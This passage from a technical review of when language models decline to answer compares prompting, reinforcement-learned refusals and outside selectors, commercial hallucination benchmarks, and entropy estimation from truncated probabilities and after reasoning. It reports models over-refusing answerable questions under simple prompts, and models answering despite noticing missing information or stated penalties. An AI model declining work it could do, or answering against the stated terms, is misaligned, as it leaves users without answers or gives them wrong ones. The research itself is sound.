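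| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 60.5% |

Zong and colleagues report that the prompt improved how well abstentions target errors by an average of 28.7% across models. Most of this comes from a 78% gain for Llama, with a slight gain for Gemini and an 8% decline for GPT-5 mini. The comparison does not include first-token entropy, which may do better than sequence confidence when answers vary in length.

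The models' decisions to answer did not match the announced payoffs. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only above a 70% chance of being right, so accuracy among the answers should exceed 70%. It was 64% for GPT-5 mini, 68% for Gemini and 48% for Llama. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, raising the announced penalty for an error from 1 point to 100 left selective risk at about 42%, although answering was then worthwhile only with near certainty. Raising the payoff for declining to 40 points lowered the risk to 28.5%, but the model still answered some questions even though a right answer earned only 1 point.

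A simpler prompt can make a model decline far too many questions. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut coverage to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama, while Gemini still answered 70% of questions. The fuller prompt also made GPT-5 mini withhold 19% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 12% for Gemini and 20% for Llama.

### Learned refusals against an outside selector

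*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) tested two approaches on one model, Qwen3-14B. In the first, reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or decline according to a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. In the second, the original model answered every question, and a separately trained selector estimated whether each answer was right. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

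They also tried a filter that takes less compute, in which they prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was true and used the probability of the word "True". They calibrated both the selector and the filter on another 500 questions. The table averages coverage over stated thresholds of 65% and 85% and pools the errors. Of the four reinforcement learning variants, it includes the one that scored best and the one whose coverage was closest to the selector's.

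| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Selective risk | Natural Questions coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, best score | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, closest coverage | 31.0% | 25.7% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

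At 31% coverage on TriviaQA, the learned refusals let through about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the selector let through 4.5. Training the selector took about 40 minutes of computing time per run, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning. But it also used 2,000 questions, while reinforcement learning used 504, so we can't conclude from this test that selectors are better in general.

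Changing the stated threshold barely affected the learned refusals. In one variant, raising it from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by only 2.0 points. Coverage fell 2.2 points in a control whose rewards ignored the threshold, so the prompt alone could explain the drop. Terven and colleagues point to a weakness in the training signal. If all sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. Training uses only the differences between rewards, so the threshold has no effect unless some replies are refusals.

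He et al. trained on 30,000 examples and got a much stronger response to stated confidence targets. They also compared their model with an outside rule, which took answers from a model trained to state its confidence and withheld any whose stated confidence was below the target. With 30-billion-parameter models, the two approaches had similar risk-coverage curves. The model that followed the target directly could reach lower coverage and responded to changes of a single percentage point, while the other model stated its confidence only in steps of ten.

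Neither approach could make up for missing knowledge. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, both models were right less than 10% of the time when they had to answer. Even when they could decline, accuracy on the questions they answered fell short of the target by an average of about 37 percentage points.

Terven and colleagues' selector had a similar problem on Natural Questions, where they used it without recalibration. Its AUROC was 0.787, up from 0.648 for the filter, but only 57% of the answers it let through were correct, below even the lower threshold of 65%. Its score under the study's scoring rule was negative, worse than declining every question. Some of the shortfall reflects strict grading, since a partial human review found correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the selector's score, but it remained negative.

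## Observation of current commercial models: how often they decline and whether their entropy can be read

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers could run and inspect themselves. The strongest models of late 2026 run on their developers' computers, and outsiders see little more than the replies. From these, they can measure how often a model declines and how often it is wrong, but they can learn much less about its entropy.

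### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes measurements of how often dozens of commercial models decline to answer factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each question has one short answer that an expert should know, and the model must answer without documents or tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

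The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An error therefore lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, and by Chow's rule a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper scored above zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Most models rarely declined. One attempted 42% of the questions, and all the others attempted at least 65%.

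The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate differs from selective risk because its denominator is the number of questions the model did not get fully right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 25, its hallucination rate is 15/40, or 37.5%, while its selective risk is 15/75, or 20%. A model that got 98 right and 2 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

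In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) misreads the hallucination rate Google reported as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates. A low rate can also come from declining almost every question. On the current list from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Version 1.1 dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

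### Similar accuracy with different error rates

The table combines results from the 2025 paper, later results on version 1, and current results on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy and either its score or its hallucination rate. The other columns are calculated from these rounded figures. Selective risk leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
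|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 (maximum effort) | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
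| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 4% | 2–5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have nearly the same accuracy in the results from Artificial Analysis. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. GPT-5.5 therefore ranks first by accuracy alone, but Gemini scores higher if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses more than about 0.13.

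Claude 4.5 Haiku shows why the hallucination rate cannot replace selective risk. Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models because it declined many questions that it could not answer. But 58% of the answers it did give were wrong, because it could answer few of the questions correctly. That share was slightly higher than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's.

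The ranges for Gemini 4 Carbon come from two published limits. Voss reports that it had the lowest hallucination rate among models with at least 45% accuracy, so its own accuracy was at least 45%. Its score was no higher than 64, the third-highest on the list, which means its accuracy was at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 gave more right answers, but Carbon made far fewer errors. Carbon would therefore outscore Fable 5.2 if the penalty for an error were above a threshold between 1.2 and 3.5 points, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

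Some newer models decline more often than their predecessors, and others less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, and that this raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. (The accuracy and score at maximum effort imply 62%, so the 50% may belong to another setting.) OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declines more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Declining more often did not lower Astra's total number of right answers, although it may still have declined some questions it could have answered.

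The results for some Claude models also come from more than one network. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, on 9% of the questions. Such a system would need a separate entropy threshold for each model.

### Developers' own figures

OpenAI's SimpleQA results from 2025 show the same trade-off as the later comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and was wrong on 75%. The newer model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

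More recent figures from OpenAI are harder to interpret because they changed on the day they were published. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available models' performance. The changes lowered Astra's reported rate from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

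Astra's 2% is also far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured. Artificial Analysis's unusual denominator explains only part of this gap. If Astra got about 60% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, it got about 20% of all the questions wrong, which is ten times OpenAI's 2%. The two tests must differ in their questions, their conditions or their definition of an error. A buyer can compare models within one test but cannot use either figure as the error rate to expect on other questions.

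### What a refusal reveals about entropy

None of these results shows why a model declined. Its entropy over the possible answers may have been high, it may have learned to refuse certain kinds of question, or it may respond strongly to the instruction to answer only when confident. Kumaran and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that token probabilities are only part of the explanation. If a provider used an entropy threshold behind its interface to withhold answers, the replies could look just like learned refusals. Neither AA-Omniscience nor OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison can distinguish the two.

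The published figures also don't show how many correct answers a model loses by declining. Artificial Analysis asks each question once and counts a refusal as final, so nobody can tell how many of Gemini 4 Carbon's refusals prevented an error. Zong and colleagues measured this for other models by making them guess after they declined.

An outsider could extend that method to test whether refusals are linked to entropy by asking each question several times with declining forbidden and measuring how widely the answers vary. They would then allow the model to decline and check whether it refuses the questions whose answers varied most. A strong association would show that refusals track uncertainty, but not that entropy causes them.

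### Computing entropy from a partial list

Measuring entropy directly requires token probabilities, and access to them differs even among one company's models. Kumaran and colleagues could record them for GPT-4o, but Zong and colleagues had none for GPT-5 mini or for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* that methods requiring logits or internal activations do not work with proprietary models whose interfaces expose neither. Before planning a threshold, an operator has to check whether the service returns probabilities for the exact model, how many tokens it lists at each position, and whether it still returns probabilities when the model reasons.

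A service that returns probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. Suppose it lists *k* of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary. Let *r* be the total probability missing from the list and p_k the smallest probability on it. No missing token can be more probable than p_k, and the missing part of the entropy is largest when the missing tokens share *r* equally. The missing part therefore lies between these limits:

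r log(1/p_k) ≤ missing entropy ≤ r log((V − k)/r)

If five listed tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the remaining probability *r* is 0.20. The listed tokens contribute 0.87 nats. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the others add between 0.78 and 2.71 nats, so the true entropy is between 1.65 and 3.58 nats. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to one, as Gabriel and Wang did with their 100 tokens, gives only 0.86 nats. With a threshold of 1 nat, a system using the rescaled value would answer a question it should decline.

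The error is small when the list covers nearly all the probability. If *r* is 0.01 and the smallest of five listed probabilities is 0.001, the two limits are less than 0.1 nats apart. Truncation therefore causes the largest errors on uncertain questions, where the list leaves out more of the probability.

Setting the threshold on graded questions with the same truncated score corrects for a general shift towards lower values, but not for errors in how the questions are ranked. Suppose the five listed tokens on another question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. These sum to 1, so the entropy is 1.16 nats with or without truncation. This question therefore has a higher truncated score than the previous one (1.16 against 0.86 nats), although its true entropy is lower.

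If the service returns only the probability of each token it wrote, an operator can still compute sequence confidence exactly. If it returns only text, the operator can ask the model for its confidence or estimate the spread of its answers by repeated sampling.

### Entropy after the model has reasoned

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which can leave little entropy in the answer itself. Suppose a model's reasoning about the painter's birthplace ends on one of four towns, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model then copies that town into its final answer with a probability of 0.99. If a single other token has the remaining 0.01, the first-token entropy of the answer is only 0.06 nats, whichever town the reasoning reached, so a threshold of 1 nat would let all four answers through.

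For an answer *A* and a reasoning text *R*, the relationship is

H(A) = H(A | R) + I(A; R)

H(A) is the entropy of the answer over repeated runs of the whole question. H(A | R) is the average entropy that remains once the model has written its reasoning, and I(A; R) is the information the reasoning gives about the answer. In the example, H(A) is about 1.3 nats and H(A | R) is 0.06, so almost all the uncertainty comes from differences in the reasoning between runs. Resampling the final answer after the same reasoning would miss that uncertainty. The operator would have to repeat the reasoning as well, which takes much more computation per sample.

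Low entropy after reasoning can also be justified, because the model may have recalled a related fact that settles the question. Entropy at the final answer does not show whether the model did this or made an arbitrary choice earlier in the text. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reasoning breaks calibration on mathematics problems, which is another reason not to reuse a threshold set on direct answers.

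Another approach is to look for uncertainty while the model reasons. Xie and colleagues monitor the text for 102 expressions of doubt about missing information, such as "impossible to determine". On well-posed problems, they measure the density of these expressions every 250 tokens and record the highest value in each text. They then use conformal prediction, which Xu and Lu applied to entropy, to set the threshold for interrupting the model, so that a new well-posed question from the same source has at most a chosen chance, such as 5%, of being interrupted.

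The rule needs only the reasoning text, so it works without token probabilities as long as the service shows that text. Xie and colleagues also report that entropy-based stopping thresholds are brittle when new questions differ from those used for calibration. But their guarantee limits only needless interruptions, not how many wrong answers get through.

A model that expresses doubt may still answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, commercial and open models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Reinforcement learning raised the rate for one Qwen3 reasoning model from 21.1% to 63.6%, but that model recognised the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so it sometimes noticed the problem and answered anyway. Training models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to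 solve it made them abstain much more consistently when they noticed that information was missing. An analysis of token entropy suggests that this training preserves uncertainty around the missing information and avoids repetitive, low-entropy self-doubt, in which a model writes that it is unsure while its next tokens are easy to predict.

Both studies mainly concern questions that leave out necessary information, rather than facts the model has not learned. If a problem asks how long a journey takes without giving the speed, a careful reader can tell from the wording that it has no determinate answer. The question about the painter's birthplace is complete and has a right answer, but its wording does not show whether the model has learned that answer. Success at spotting incomplete problems is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognise when it does not know a fact.
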